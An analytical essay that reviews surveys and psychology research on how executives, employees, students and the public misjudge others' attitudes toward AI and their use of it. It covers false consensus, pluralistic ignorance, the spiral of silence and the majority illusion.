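Middle managers have to make AI work in daily operations, and they are more cautious about it than their superiors. Korst, Puntoni and Tambe attribute the difference to the two groups' roles, time horizons and experience of AI's current limits in *Managers and Executives Disagree on AI—and It's Costing Companies* (2026). Their figures appear to come from a summer 2025 survey of about 800 decision-makers at large US companies, which they report in full in *Accountable Acceleration* (2025). The Wharton School sponsored the survey, and GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy where Korst is a partner, carried it out.

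| Answer | Vice presidents and above | Managers and directors |
|---|---|---|
| Company's return on generative AI is significantly positive | 45% | 27% |
| Company is adopting generative AI much quicker than others | 56% | 28% |
| Excited | 64% | 54% |
| Optimistic | 55% | 62% |
| Cautious | 28% | 46% |
| Generative AI leads to declines in employees' skills | 53% | 35% |

Managers and directors were more likely than senior executives to call themselves optimistic and less likely to think that AI erodes skills, so the senior group is not more positive on every question. The groups differ most clearly on the company's own record, for which senior executives are more responsible. In Business Travel News, Korst suggests that people higher in an organisation are more likely to report positive returns. An executive who approved a $10 million AI budget has a reason to believe it is succeeding, though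 she may also have seen accounts that her managers haven't.

Everyone in this survey described their own view or their company's progress, so the results show that views differ by rank, but not whether executives misjudge what their managers think.

### Do executives underestimate use?

Another widely quoted comparison suggests that leaders underestimate how much their staff use AI. In McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees’ AI use*, executives estimated that 4% of employees use generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees reported doing so. McKinsey, which like BCG advises companies on AI, surveyed 118 US executives and 3,002 employees in late 2024.

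The chart's description suggests that the 4% is the share of executives who answered "already", or about five people, rather than an average estimate of staff use. Executives chose between answers such as "already", "within 1 year" and "1–5 years", and their answers add up to 100%. An executive who knew that 13% of her staff were heavy users could still have answered "within 1 year" if she was thinking of employees in general.

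The later answers are more informative. Among employees, 47% were already heavy users or expected to be within a year, while 20% of executives gave one of those answers. Executives seem to have expected slower adoption than employees, but McKinsey's summary of the gap, "three times more likely", is too precise.

Those figures are also two years old. BCG (2026) surveyed 11,749 workers in 14 markets and found that 74% of white-collar staff without management duties used AI regularly, up more than 20 percentage points. SHRM's figure for all workers is 41%, lower partly because many jobs involve little office work.

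### How both errors could happen together

Leaders could overestimate employees' enthusiasm for AI and underestimate their use of it if employees feign enthusiasm and hide use. Suppose an accountant's firm buys an AI assistant. She praises it at the launch because her boss chose it. She finds it slow and hardly opens it, but she regularly uses ChatGPT on her phone, against company rules. From her praise and the login records, her boss wrongly concludes both that she is keen on AI and that she barely uses it.

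In WRITER's survey, 16% of employees used AI systems that their employer had explicitly banned, and more than a third of executives admitted that they lacked full visibility or control over the tools their staff used. Employees have reason to hide such use because they could be punished and colleagues may think them lazy. In a 2026 WalkMe survey, 78% of executives wanted to discipline unapproved use, though only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, according to Fortune (2026).

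Executives may also assume that AI helps their staff as much as it helps them, and that their staff are pleased with it too. The CHRO Association reports on a survey by the AI training company Section in which nearly 80% of top executives said AI saved them at least four hours a week, while 40% of employees said it saved them no time.

This explanation is plausible, but the surveys don't show the same leaders making both mistakes. A company could check by asking its executives what percentage of staff like AI and what percentage use it every day, then surveying staff anonymously on whether they do.

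Many leaders don't think their staff are enthusiastic. Built In's *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* cites a study in which 45% of chief executives said that most of their employees were resistant or openly hostile to AI. TechRadar's *Two-thirds of managers think employees are fearful of the impact of AI* reports a survey of 3,000 managers by Beautiful.ai, which sells AI presentation software. In it, 64% believed that their employees feared AI would make them less valuable. Some of the difference from the 76% may come from the questions, since a manager who believes that her staff are both excited about AI and afraid of it could agree with either statement.

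## How both sides can believe they are outnumbered

An illustrator who enjoys using AI and a programmer who hates it may each think that almost everyone holds the opposite view. If everyone is either for or against AI, at most one of them can be right about being outnumbered.

Suppose that everyone either supports or opposes AI. A supporter feels outnumbered if they think less than half of people support it, and a critic feels outnumbered if they think more than half do. For both camps to feel outnumbered, critics must on average give the higher estimate of support. For example, supporters might guess that 40% of people support AI, while critics guess that 60% do.

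That condition applies to whole camps, and some members of each can feel outnumbered even when it isn't met. Suppose that 60 of 100 supporters guess that 70% of the public supports generative AI and the other 40 guess 40%, for an average of 58%. Among 100 critics, 60 guess that 30% of the public supports it and 40 guess 60%, for an average of 42%. Each camp on average believes it has the majority, yet 40 people in each feel outnumbered. If those 80 people complain the most, a reader could easily conclude that both camps as a whole feel outnumbered.

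People who claim to belong to a silent majority believe that most of the public agrees with them but that few of those who speak up do. For example, supporters of generative AI could think that 65% of the public is on their side but only 30% of the posts they read are, and critics could think the same about their own side and the news they read. Both groups can be right about what they read because they read different things, but they can't both be right about the public.

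### What the false consensus effect predicts

For both sides to believe they are outnumbered, supporters of AI must give a lower estimate of public support than critics do. People usually err in the opposite direction. They overestimate how many others share their view, which is called the false consensus effect, so supporters should give the higher estimate.

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that said either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". After privately agreeing or refusing, the students estimated how many others would agree. The 48 who agreed put the share at 62% on average, and the 32 who refused put it at 33%. Both groups thought they were in the majority, but only 40% of the students had refused.

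The effect also appeared when 80 students described their own habits, traits and expectations. On 32 of 34 items, students who placed themselves in a category thought it was more common than the other students did. The differences were large for political expectations and negligible for everyday activities such as playing tennis. Some projection is reasonable, because a person who knows little about others can treat their own view as one piece of evidence.

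In a survey about guns, people on both sides tended to think they were in the majority. *Most Americans Think Their Opinion on Guns is Widely Shared* (Wilson, 2016) reports the responses of an opt-in sample of 5,117 Time magazine readers, who said whether a gun in the home increases the risk of death and then guessed how many Americans believe it does. Readers who believed it does guessed on average that more than half of Americans share that belief, while those who disagreed tended to guess that less than half do.

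Even with false consensus, both camps can be wrong in the same direction. Ross and colleagues give the example that abusive parents and other parents might all underestimate how common child abuse is. Suppose that 60% of people support AI, but supporters guess 45% and critics guess 35%. Supporters give the higher estimate, as the effect predicts, but still wrongly believe they are outnumbered, while critics wrongly believe they are the majority. A shared error like this can make the majority feel outnumbered, but it can't make both camps feel that way.

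### When neither side has a majority

Critics and supporters of AI can both be minorities if enough people belong to neither camp. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52% of Americans said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, so each side could correctly say that most people don't share its view.

False consensus can also occur when there is a large middle group. Supporters might guess that 25% of people support AI and 35% oppose it, while critics guess 10% and 45%. Each camp guesses a higher share for its own view than the other camp does, but neither thinks that half of people share its view.

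A group can lack majority support and still outnumber its opponents. In Gallup's survey, critics outnumber supporters by more than four to one, so a critic who feels outnumbered must be counting people in the middle as opponents, perhaps because many of them use AI anyway. A supporter might also count them as opponents because those people want more regulation.

### When the two sides have different people in mind

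Suppose 4 of the 20 people in an illustration studio like AI, as do 16 of the 20 in a software firm. The four illustrators who like it would be right to think they are outnumbered at work, and so would the four programmers who don't. Attitudes do seem to differ by profession. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, mentions illustrators and lawyers among the groups that expressed more negative sentiments about generative AI.

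The other 32 people in the example are in the majority where they work. When a workplace is split into two camps, the smaller camp has fewer than half the people. So if everyone judged only their own workplace, and judged it correctly, fewer than half of all workers would feel outnumbered. Differences between workplaces can explain why some supporters and some critics feel outnumbered, but not why most supporters and most critics would.

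Many more people can feel outnumbered if they judge by groups they don't belong to. A supporter may judge by the replies under an AI-made advertisement, where nine in ten comments are hostile, and a critic by technology companies' announcements, where nine in ten are enthusiastic. If all supporters and critics did this, they would all feel outnumbered, however public opinion was divided.

This explanation fits the public argument about AI, but it is still a guess. A pollster could check it by asking people to estimate how many others support AI and then asking whom they had pictured.

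### When they answer different questions

A critic who never uses AI may compare herself with everyone who does, while a supporter may compare himself with everyone who disapproves. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, at least 69% of American adults had used AI tools, but 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Many people who use AI also expect it to do more harm than good, so the critic and the supporter are both right that they are outnumbered.

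European figures could also lead both supporters and critics of AI to believe they are outnumbered. CEDMO's *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe* reports that 63% of respondents in nine countries had tried ChatGPT by the end of 2025, while attitudes to AI remained divided. Of those who had tried it, 77% did so out of curiosity, which does not indicate approval, but 83% found it useful.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites a survey in which 63% of the British public considered large language models beneficial and 47% were concerned about their use, so at least 10% must have given both answers. A critic who counts the whole 63% as opponents will feel outnumbered, while a supporter who counts the whole 47% as opponents will feel that the country is almost evenly split.

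### Pluralistic ignorance on campus

So far, nobody has had to hide a view. When people do hide their views, others can misjudge even the group they know best.

In a classic study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton University students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 132 students answered on an 11-point scale in the first survey, and that 242 students in the second also rated their friends. Students considered themselves less comfortable than both their friends and the average student. They can't all be right, because students can't all be below their own average.

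*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes an earlier survey with a similar result. Almost two-thirds of students thought getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements as their own view, but over 60% chose one of them as the general attitude on campus.

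The students could see one another drinking, but not one another's misgivings. Each knew that their own drinking was partly for show but assumed that everyone else's was sincere. Over time, this mistake moved male students' own attitudes towards the norm they thought the others held.

Schroeder and Prentice then tested whether correcting the mistake would change behaviour. First-year students at Princeton attended one of two kinds of discussion soon after they arrived. In one, they learned that students overestimate their peers' comfort with drinking, and talked about why. In the other, they discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students who had attended the first kind reported drinking significantly less than the others. Drinking was self-reported and only some of the participants took part in the follow-up, but the result suggests that the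 misjudgement had been helping to sustain the norm.

AI use could mislead people in the same way. On a campus where students see their classmates using ChatGPT but not their unease about it, critics would feel more outnumbered than they are. Supporters would make the same mistake on an artists' forum where members post criticism of AI but don't mention using it. The drinking studies make both situations plausible, but they don't show that either exists.

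### How strong the spiral of silence is

People who feel outnumbered do speak less, as the first step in Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence holds, but the tendency is usually weak. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between feeling that others agree and expressing a political opinion. In a group where half feel supported and half speak up, a correlation of 0.10 means that about 55% of those who feel supported speak up, compared with 45% of the rest.

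The correlation was no weaker online. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they experience directly. In the same imaginary group, that would mean about 67% against 33%. When AI is changing someone's job, talking about it with family may be closer to this case than to the average one.

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to show that silence leads to more silence, because a correlation isn't enough. Matthes notes in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* that few have done so. Matthes surveyed people three times about unemployment and found support for the theory's prediction that changes in how people perceive the climate of opinion go with changes in speaking out.

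Some people also speak up even when they think most others disagree. Spiral of silence theory calls them the "hardcore". *A Spiral of Silence for Some* (Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer, 2010) examined how people's certainty about their views affects whether they express them. If the most certain people on both sides of the AI debate keep talking while the others fall silent, mild supporters and mild critics will each hear only the most certain of their opponents.

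Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, found a stronger effect on Reddit, a site divided into discussion communities called subreddits. They used a language model to suggest contentious topics for twelve political subreddits and had members check that the topics were acceptable there. They then collected 439 survey responses about whether members would post their opinions. People who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72% of the time and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote a post they agreed with.

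The researchers had expected active moderation to protect minority opinions, but people were less willing to share them in subreddits with stricter moderation and more willing in subreddits they considered diverse. The effect may look larger than in the earlier studies because the researchers sought out topics that divide a community and asked people what they would do instead of observing what they did. None of these studies is about AI.

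### Saying what others want to hear

Some people go beyond staying silent and express a view they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. An employee who privately dislikes the company's AI assistant but praises it in a meeting removes one critic from view and adds one apparent supporter. If three critics do this on a team of six critics and four supporters, the team will appear to have three critics and seven supporters.

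*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) summarises Kuran's argument that such arrangements can last for years and then collapse suddenly, as the East German regime did in 1989, once people discover how many others share their doubts. Kuran argued that the collapse is sudden because people differ in how many others must speak out before they will.

Suppose that all ten members of a team dislike the assistant, but only one criticises it openly. Two others would join in if they heard two critics. The other seven would need to hear three, four, five and so on, up to nine for the last person. The first critic stays alone because nobody is willing to be second. Then one of the two accepts a job elsewhere and no longer minds being second. The third person now hears two critics and joins in, the fourth hears three and does the same, and soon all ten are complaining, although nobody's opinion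 of the assistant has changed.

The theory is hard to use as evidence for a particular hidden majority, because before the collapse a team that is pretending sounds exactly like a team that is content. Supporters and critics of AI can therefore both claim that their own cascade is about to begin. Only a method that protects people's privacy, such as a list experiment, can show whether a team is pretending.

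People may also conceal a change of mind because they expect a worse reaction than they would get. *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025) studied Democrats and Republicans who moved away from their party's position on issues such as abortion, immigration and gun control. In the first main study, 500 people rated on a seven-point scale either how strongly a fellow party member would reject them for changing position, or how strongly they would reject a fellow party member who did so. The average prediction was 3.95, while the average reaction was 2.59.

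The second study put 139 pairs of people from the same party in a live chat. Afterwards, one member of each pair learned that the other's agreement with the party's position had dropped by one point on a seven-point scale. The person whose agreement had dropped predicted how their partner would react, and 79% expected a harsher reaction than their partner reported. About 19% thought their partner would ask to work with someone else, but only 8% of partners did.

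That last comparison matters because people might describe themselves as more tolerant than they are. The gap shrank when money was involved. Participants expected their partners to keep 5.7 cents of a ten-cent bonus, and the partners kept 5.2. Across ten studies with 4,535 participants, people consistently overestimated the social penalty for dissent, apparently because they thought it would make them look more disloyal than it did. Most participants dealt with one stranger at a time, so the results may not apply to old friends or online crowds.

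An artist who has come to like an AI tool may likewise overestimate how much her friends would criticize her. Some of her fear would be justified, since the Duke experiments found that people think less of colleagues who use AI. But if doubters in both camps overestimate the risk of speaking up and keep quiet, each camp will look more united than it is, to its own members and to its opponents. Spelman and colleagues studied political parties, so their result is only a reason to suspect that the same thing happens with AI.

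### The majority illusion

People can also misjudge which view is more common when everyone is honest, because some people have more contacts than others. In a group of ten, for example, only Priya and Sam might support AI. If each of the other eight knows Priya, Sam and one other ordinary member, two-thirds of the people they know support AI, although only two in ten members do. Network researchers call this the majority illusion.

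If Priya and Sam don't know each other, all eight of her contacts oppose AI, and so do all eight of his. When the members estimate support from the people they know, the two supporters estimate 0% and the eight critics estimate 67%. All ten believe they are outnumbered, but only the supporters are right. The critics give the higher estimate, as the condition for mutual minority belief requires, even though nobody has concealed anything or miscounted.

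The result depends on who is popular. If the two supporters were ordinary members who knew each other, the other six ordinary members would know no supporters, and Priya and Sam would each know two supporters out of eight. All the critics would then correctly believe they were in the majority.

Social media networks can be far more lopsided than this one. A technology executive with a million followers can show a favourable post about AI to many critics, read hundreds of hostile replies, and conclude that supporters are rare. A famous illustrator who attacks AI could get similar replies from supporters and conclude that critics are rare. The arithmetic behind the illusion is certain, but estimating how often it happens would require data on what the owners of the most-followed accounts think of AI, who follows them, and what those followers believe about the public.

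### Posts compared with surveyed opinion

A small share of users write most of what appears online. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that among American adults on Twitter, now X, 10% of users produced 97% of the tweets about national politics. Zhao and colleagues note that most members of online communities only read. Some don't post because another member has already made their point, and others because they are uncomfortable saying what they think.

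When a few users write most of the posts on a site, small differences in who posts can make opinion there look very different from what most users think. Suppose a site's 100 users are evenly divided over AI, and ten of them write 97% of the posts. If seven of those ten are critics, roughly 70% of the posts will be critical. But the group that posts most can also be the majority. If 70 of the 100 users were critics, the same posts would accurately reflect the users' views.

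On r/politics, a large subreddit for American political news, liberals are a majority, but the posts make that majority look larger than it is. Zhao and colleagues found that 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal, while 74.4% of the shared content came from liberal-leaning sources. A conservative member would be right to feel outnumbered but would probably overestimate by how much. Part of the gap may arise because members can post only links to approved news outlets, and because the researchers judged the politics of the outlet rather than of the person who posted the link.

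Posts about AI may not lean the way many supporters think. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, studies that used software to classify large numbers of social media posts as positive or negative found cautious optimism about generative AI. Those studies date from 2024 or earlier, and opinion can shift, as it did in China, where early enthusiasm for ChatGPT gradually gave way to concern. A post praising ChatGPT for fixing a spreadsheet also counts as positive, even if its author wants the government to restrict AI.

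Responses to a public consultation in Japan were much more negative about AI than responses to a survey of Japanese adults. *Hierarchical Narrative Analysis* (2024) examined 2,998 comments that individuals sent to the country's Agency for Cultural Affairs about AI and copyright, and classified 2,721 (91%) as negative. In Pew's 2025 survey, 64% of the Japanese adults who leaned one way or the other were mainly concerned about AI.

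A copyright consultation is likely to attract many artists who fear that AI companies will copy their work, so some of the difference probably comes from who chose to comment. Some must also come from the subject, because a person can be excited about AI in daily life and still object to how companies train it. To separate these two causes, researchers would have to ask a random sample of a platform's users the same question about AI and then read what those users had posted.

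## What people think others think and do

Most surveys about AI ask people for their own views. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, examines what people believe others think. In an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 people, participants consistently underestimated how positive others' attitudes to AI were. This made them less willing to adopt AI themselves, with medium-sized effects.

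Whether people expected AI to bring results and how risky they thought it was partly explained the link. An office worker who believes her colleagues are uninterested in AI may conclude that it works badly or is dangerous, and decide not to use it. A survey alone couldn't establish that beliefs about others come first, because people with no interest in AI may just assume that others have none either. The claim that the misjudgement lowers adoption therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

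The paper's abstract gives neither the participants' country nor the method of calculating the gap, and both affect what the result means. A common method is to have everyone rate their own attitude and that of "most people", then compare the averages. Suppose engineering students rate their own attitude 5.5 out of 7 on average and most people's 4.5. Their guess is a point too low if they were picturing one another, but it may be accurate or even too high if they were picturing the public. Only 9% of American adults told Pew in June 2026 that they were mainly excited about AI, so it would be hard to underestimate the public's enthusiasm by much.

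The abstract also reports the direction of error only for everyone combined, not separately for people who like AI and people who don't. If both camps underestimated support equally, supporters would feel more outnumbered than they are, and critics less. Both camps could feel outnumbered only if critics gave higher estimates of support than supporters did, which the combined result doesn't rule out.

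### How many Americans write messages with chatbots

Researchers have studied beliefs about use more often than beliefs about approval. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, surveyed 647 Americans on Prolific in November 2024. On average, participants guessed that 42.4% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone, and that 31.6% did so at least once a week. Of the participants, 45.7% had done so in the past two weeks, including 37.9% who had done so on at least two days. Zhu and Molnar conclude that people underestimate how common this is.

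That conclusion holds only if the participants resembled the country, and they probably didn't. In the sample, 72% had used a chatbot in the past two weeks, while Pew found in August 2024 that only a third of American adults had ever used one. Writing messages with a chatbot counts as using one, so the guess of 42.4% was probably too high for the country. It would be too low only if about one adult in ten had used a chatbot but denied it to Pew, and almost every user had written messages with one.

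Participants thought the practice was rarer among their friends, relatives and close colleagues. They guessed that 34.0% of these people had ever done it and that 24.8% did it weekly. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may be particularly naive about those they know best. That would make sense if people hide their use of AI most carefully from those who would mind, such as a friend reading a thank-you note. But nobody surveyed the friends, relatives and colleagues, so it is unclear how accurate the guesses were. They were too low if this group used chatbots as much as the participants did, but may have been about right if it was typical of Americans.

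The study also measured suspicion indirectly. Participants read a message from someone called Alex and rated Alex's character. Some learned that Alex had written it alone, some that AI had written all of it, and some that it could be either. If people in doubt average the two impressions according to how likely they think each is, their ratings reveal that likelihood:

p = (rating if human − rating if uncertain) ÷ (rating if human − rating if AI)

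Alex's average rating, on a standardised scale, was 0.39 as a known human writer, 0.13 when AI use was uncertain and −0.94 when AI wrote the message. Uncertainty therefore lowered the rating by 0.26, about a fifth of the 1.33 drop for AI. Participants told nothing about how Alex wrote the message rated Alex as highly as the known human writer. They could believe that a third of the country writes messages with AI every week and still not suspect that Alex had used it.

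A second experiment gave the same result, according to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*. Molnar was surprised that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely than others to suspect that someone else had.

### Explaining a concept and drafting an essay

College students can guess their classmates' AI use quite accurately. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of Middlebury College in Vermont, found only a small gap between students' own use and what they believed about their peers' use.

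Dartmouth College students overestimated how many of their peers frequently used AI, by much more for some tasks than others, according to a November 2026 paper by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon cited in *Generative AI in Higher Education*. While 66.4% of students reported frequently using AI to explain difficult concepts, students thought 72.3% of their peers did. For drafting essays, 17.0% reported frequent use, but students thought 63.4% of their peers used it frequently. The researchers also found large gaps for misuse in their anonymous national sample.

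Concealment may explain some of the 46-point gap for essays. In the Vietnamese list experiment, the estimated share who had cheated was about two and a half times the share who admitted it. If Dartmouth students hid essay drafting to the same extent, the true figure would be about 42%, still 21 points below what their classmates believed. Using a method that reduces social desirability bias, Reiter and colleagues estimated that 16% of German students had used AI in an exam or assignment without declaring it, while 69% had used AI for university work of some kind. The behaviours and countries differ, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole gap at Dartmouth to lying.

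Students probably overestimate how common it is to draft essays with AI because they hear so much about it through lecturers' warnings, gossip and headlines such as *New York Magazine*'s "Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College".

These beliefs may affect behaviour. At Dartmouth, 39.9% of students felt they had to use AI on assignments outside class because so many of their peers did. Stone (2025), in another paper titled *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 733 American undergraduates and found that they overestimated how much their peers cheated with AI. In that sample, 41% had used AI in ways their instructors had explicitly banned. Students who thought cheating was more common were also more likely to cheat. The belief may have led them to cheat, or they may have adopted it to justify cheating they had already done.

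### What teachers and students think of each other

In *Are they just delegating?*, Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026) asked 236 university teachers and students in Germany how often they used AI for six academic tasks, such as literature research, writing and coding, and how much of each task they left to it. Each group then predicted the other's answers. Students earned a cash bonus for accurate predictions, and teachers earned a larger donation to a charity of their choice.

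Teachers and students each overestimated how much the other group used AI. Teachers thought students used it very often and handed over much of their work to it. Students assumed that teachers used AI about as much as they did, although teachers reported using it less for most tasks. Teachers who overestimate students' use may impose stricter rules than the class needs, and students may feel entitled to use AI because they believe their lecturer does.

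The paper reports average errors of 1.02 points on a five-point scale of frequency and 25.9 points on a 100-point scale of delegation. These figures average the size of each error, whether the guess was too high or too low, so they exaggerate how far the average guess was from the truth. If half the teachers guess 2 and half guess 4 when the true answer is 3, the average guess is right, but the average error is 1 point.

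Students scored 0.35 points higher than teachers on frequency of use. If students assumed that teachers used AI as much as students did, their average guess would be only about a third of a point too high. Most of their 1-point error would then come from individual guesses scattered above and below the truth. The study is therefore good evidence of the direction of the error, but weaker evidence of its size.

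### When "others" can mean anyone

British and American adults also expected others to use AI in personal messages more than they would themselves. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of representative samples in both countries. Participants saw examples of AI tools that alter a person's text, voice or appearance on video. In Britain, 477 people rated how likely they and others were to use each tool, and the averages were 2.80 out of 5 for themselves and 3.73 for others. In the United States, 765 people rated either themselves or others, and the averages were 40 out of 100 for themselves and 71 for others.

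Purcell and colleagues describe this as overestimating others' use, but they didn't measure how many people used the tools. The gap shows that people expected others to differ from themselves, which can't be true of everyone if "others" means the rest of the population. But "others" could mean something else, and Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, notes that the researchers deliberately left the word broad. For example, if each of ten friends independently has a 40% chance of using such a tool, the chance that at least one of them will is over 99%. A high rating for "others" can therefore be correct even if most people never use the tool.

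Another limitation is that the researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were in wide use, so most participants were predicting the future of an unfamiliar technology.

A gap between what experts believe about the public and what the public reports is also hard to interpret. 79% of AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey thought people used AI several times a day, while 27% of the public said they did. EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers' AI trust and use* treats this gap as the experts' mistake, but experts may count AI that most people don't notice, such as spam filters or the software that picks the next video. Like the share of executives who believe their staff are enthusiastic, the 79% is the share of experts who gave that answer, not their average guess at how many people use AI that often.

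### Why the errors go both ways

The table collects these results. The comparison figures are self-reported, so concealment could make some of them too low.

| Sample | Country | What they estimated | Their answer | Comparison figure | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 309 in a survey, 761 in experiments | Not given in abstract | Others' attitudes to AI | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | Too negative |
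| 647 Prolific users | US | Americans who have ever written messages with a chatbot | 42.4% | 45.7% of the sample; at most about a third of the country | Too low for the sample, probably too high for the country |
| Middlebury students | US | Peers' use of AI | Close to reported use | Students' own reports | Small gap |
| Dartmouth students | US | Peers who often use AI to explain concepts | 72.3% | 66.4% | Slightly too high |
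| Dartmouth students | US | Peers who often use AI to draft essays | 63.4% | 17.0% | Far too high |
| 733 undergraduates | US | Peers' cheating with AI | Not given in abstract | Students' own reports | Too high |
| 236 university teachers and students | Germany | The other group's AI use | Average miss of 1.02 points out of 5 | The other group's own reports | Too high |
| 477 adults | UK | Likelihood that others use AI in messages | 3.73 out of 5 | 2.80 for oneself | Higher than for oneself; true use unknown |
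| 765 adults | US | Likelihood that others use AI in messages | 71 out of 100 | 40 for oneself | Higher than for oneself; true use unknown |
| 1,013 AI experts | US | Whether people use AI several times a day | 79% said yes | 27% of the public | Too high by the public's own count |

The same person could overestimate some uses of AI and underestimate others. A student might guess about right how many classmates use AI to understand a theorem, because she can think of her study group. She might guess too high for how many have AI write their essays, because she remembers two who boasted about it and a lecturer's warning. She might guess too low for how many of her friends use it for birthday messages, because she can't think of anyone who has admitted it. Each guess depends on what she has noticed, and people boast about some uses, talk freely about others and hide the rest.

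The same guess can be too high for one reference group and too low for another, as with the 42.4%. People who aren't sure of a percentage also tend to guess towards the middle of the scale, so they overestimate rare behaviour and underestimate common behaviour. This could help explain a guess of 40% when the truth is 20%. It can't by itself explain the Dartmouth guess about essays, because that guess and the true figure were on opposite sides of the middle.

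### Users expect more use than non-users do

For the belief in a silent majority, the difference between the two camps' estimates matters more than whether people guess too high or too low on average. The studies of AI use also agree more about this difference. At Middlebury, groups of students who used AI more also gave higher estimates of their peers' use. In Zhu and Molnar's survey, people who used chatbots more thought that more Americans, and more of their own friends, wrote messages with them.

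Purcell and colleagues found a similar pattern with approval. People who rated the use of a tool 10 points more acceptable expected others to be about 3 points more likely to use it, and themselves about 8 points more likely. They apparently expected scruples to influence others less than themselves, so someone who objects to AI-written messages may well feel that others don't share the objection. But that person would still tend to expect less use by others than someone with no objection would.

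All these results fit the false consensus effect. If users think AI use is more common than non-users do, the two groups can't both believe, on average, that they are outnumbered on use. This is the closest evidence so far on whether supporters and critics both feel outnumbered, and it suggests they don't. However, critics might give lower estimates of use than supporters but higher estimates of approval, for example if they assume that everyone they know of who uses AI also approves of it.

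### Benefits for oneself and for others

Americans tend to think that ChatGPT benefits them more than it benefits other people. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) found this in a national survey of 1,004 people, reported in *I see a double-edged sword*. Participants also considered themselves better than others at using ChatGPT critically, ethically and efficiently. Psychologists have found the same pattern with other media. People tend to think that advertising and propaganda sway others more than themselves (the third-person effect), but that worthwhile messages do more for them than for others (the first-person effect).

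Americans' belief that they are better than others at using ChatGPT is partly mistaken if "others" means Americans in general, because the average American can't be better than the average American. Confidence seems to play a part, since the gap they perceived between their own skill and others' varied with how much they thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not with how much they actually knew.

People who saw themselves as much more skilled than others were less supportive of government regulation of ChatGPT and more supportive of programmes that teach people to use it. Confident users may see regulation as a burden on themselves and think the lessons are for other people, even though doubts about others' competence could also be a reason to want stricter rules.

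The result also suggests how supporters could feel outnumbered. A woman who thinks ChatGPT helps her more than it helps her neighbours may assume that they like it less than she does. That would fit with people underestimating others' positive attitudes, but Chung and colleagues measured beliefs about benefits, not about how many people approve.

### Telling people the true figures

People don't always believe the figures they see about what others think and do, and their opinions may stay the same even when they believe them. In the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, parents who saw a higher figure for teenagers' AI use raised their estimates only partway toward it, and their support for a ban hardly changed.

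Learning what others do may influence people more when they are choosing a tool for themselves. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in Britain to imagine a new job at a consulting firm, where they had to write a market analysis and could get help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In some versions, their colleagues or manager usually asked the AI tool, and in others they usually asked the analyst. Participants then read which one they had chosen and that the client disliked the report.

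Participants felt more regret when the choice went against the office habit, and more when the choice was to use AI. The extra regret from choosing AI was smaller in offices where AI was the usual choice. It made no significant difference whether the habit was the manager's or the colleagues'. Fear of regret could therefore lead employees to copy whatever they think is normal, even if they have misjudged it. But the participants didn't make the choice themselves, and the researchers told them the habit of an imaginary office rather than correcting their beliefs about a real one.

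Kornowicz and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments on choices. In one, people were more likely to adopt an algorithm after seeing others use it than after learning how accurate it was. In the other, people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm reversed when using it was the norm.

A Dartmouth student who thinks 63% of classmates often draft essays with AI might feel less pressure to do so after learning that only 17% report it. The same figure could encourage a student who had thought almost nobody did. The Princeton discussions about drinking led first-year students to drink less, so correcting beliefs about AI use is worth testing, but those students talked about the mistake at length instead of just reading a number.

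Accurate figures might also improve relations between teachers and students. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, reports that people greatly overestimate how dishonest others are and that correcting this belief can increase social trust. Albers and colleagues could test this by showing half their teachers the students' real answers and then asking what rules the teachers would set.

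An Australian trial will come closer to testing the effect of correcting people's beliefs about how others use and view AI. Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025, *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*) planned to ask 200 university students, half of them women, about their own use and views of generative AI. The students would also guess what percentage of their peers used it and considered it morally acceptable, and what employers thought of it. The closest guesses would earn bonuses. Women tend to use these tools less than men, and the researchers suspect that some groups underestimate how widely others accept the tools.

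In the second stage, half of another 300 students would read about how much employers value AI skills. The researchers would compare the two groups' beliefs about employers, planned use of AI, willingness to pay for an AI course, and views on undisclosed use. The trial's registry entry, last updated in November 2025, lists no results.

The trial has two weaknesses as a study of silent majorities. The information it provides is about employers, so even a large effect would not show what happens when students learn their classmates' real opinions. Its planned list experiment on whether undisclosed AI use is acceptable also has only 75 students in each group. If counts vary as much as they did in Vietnam, comparing two groups will give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

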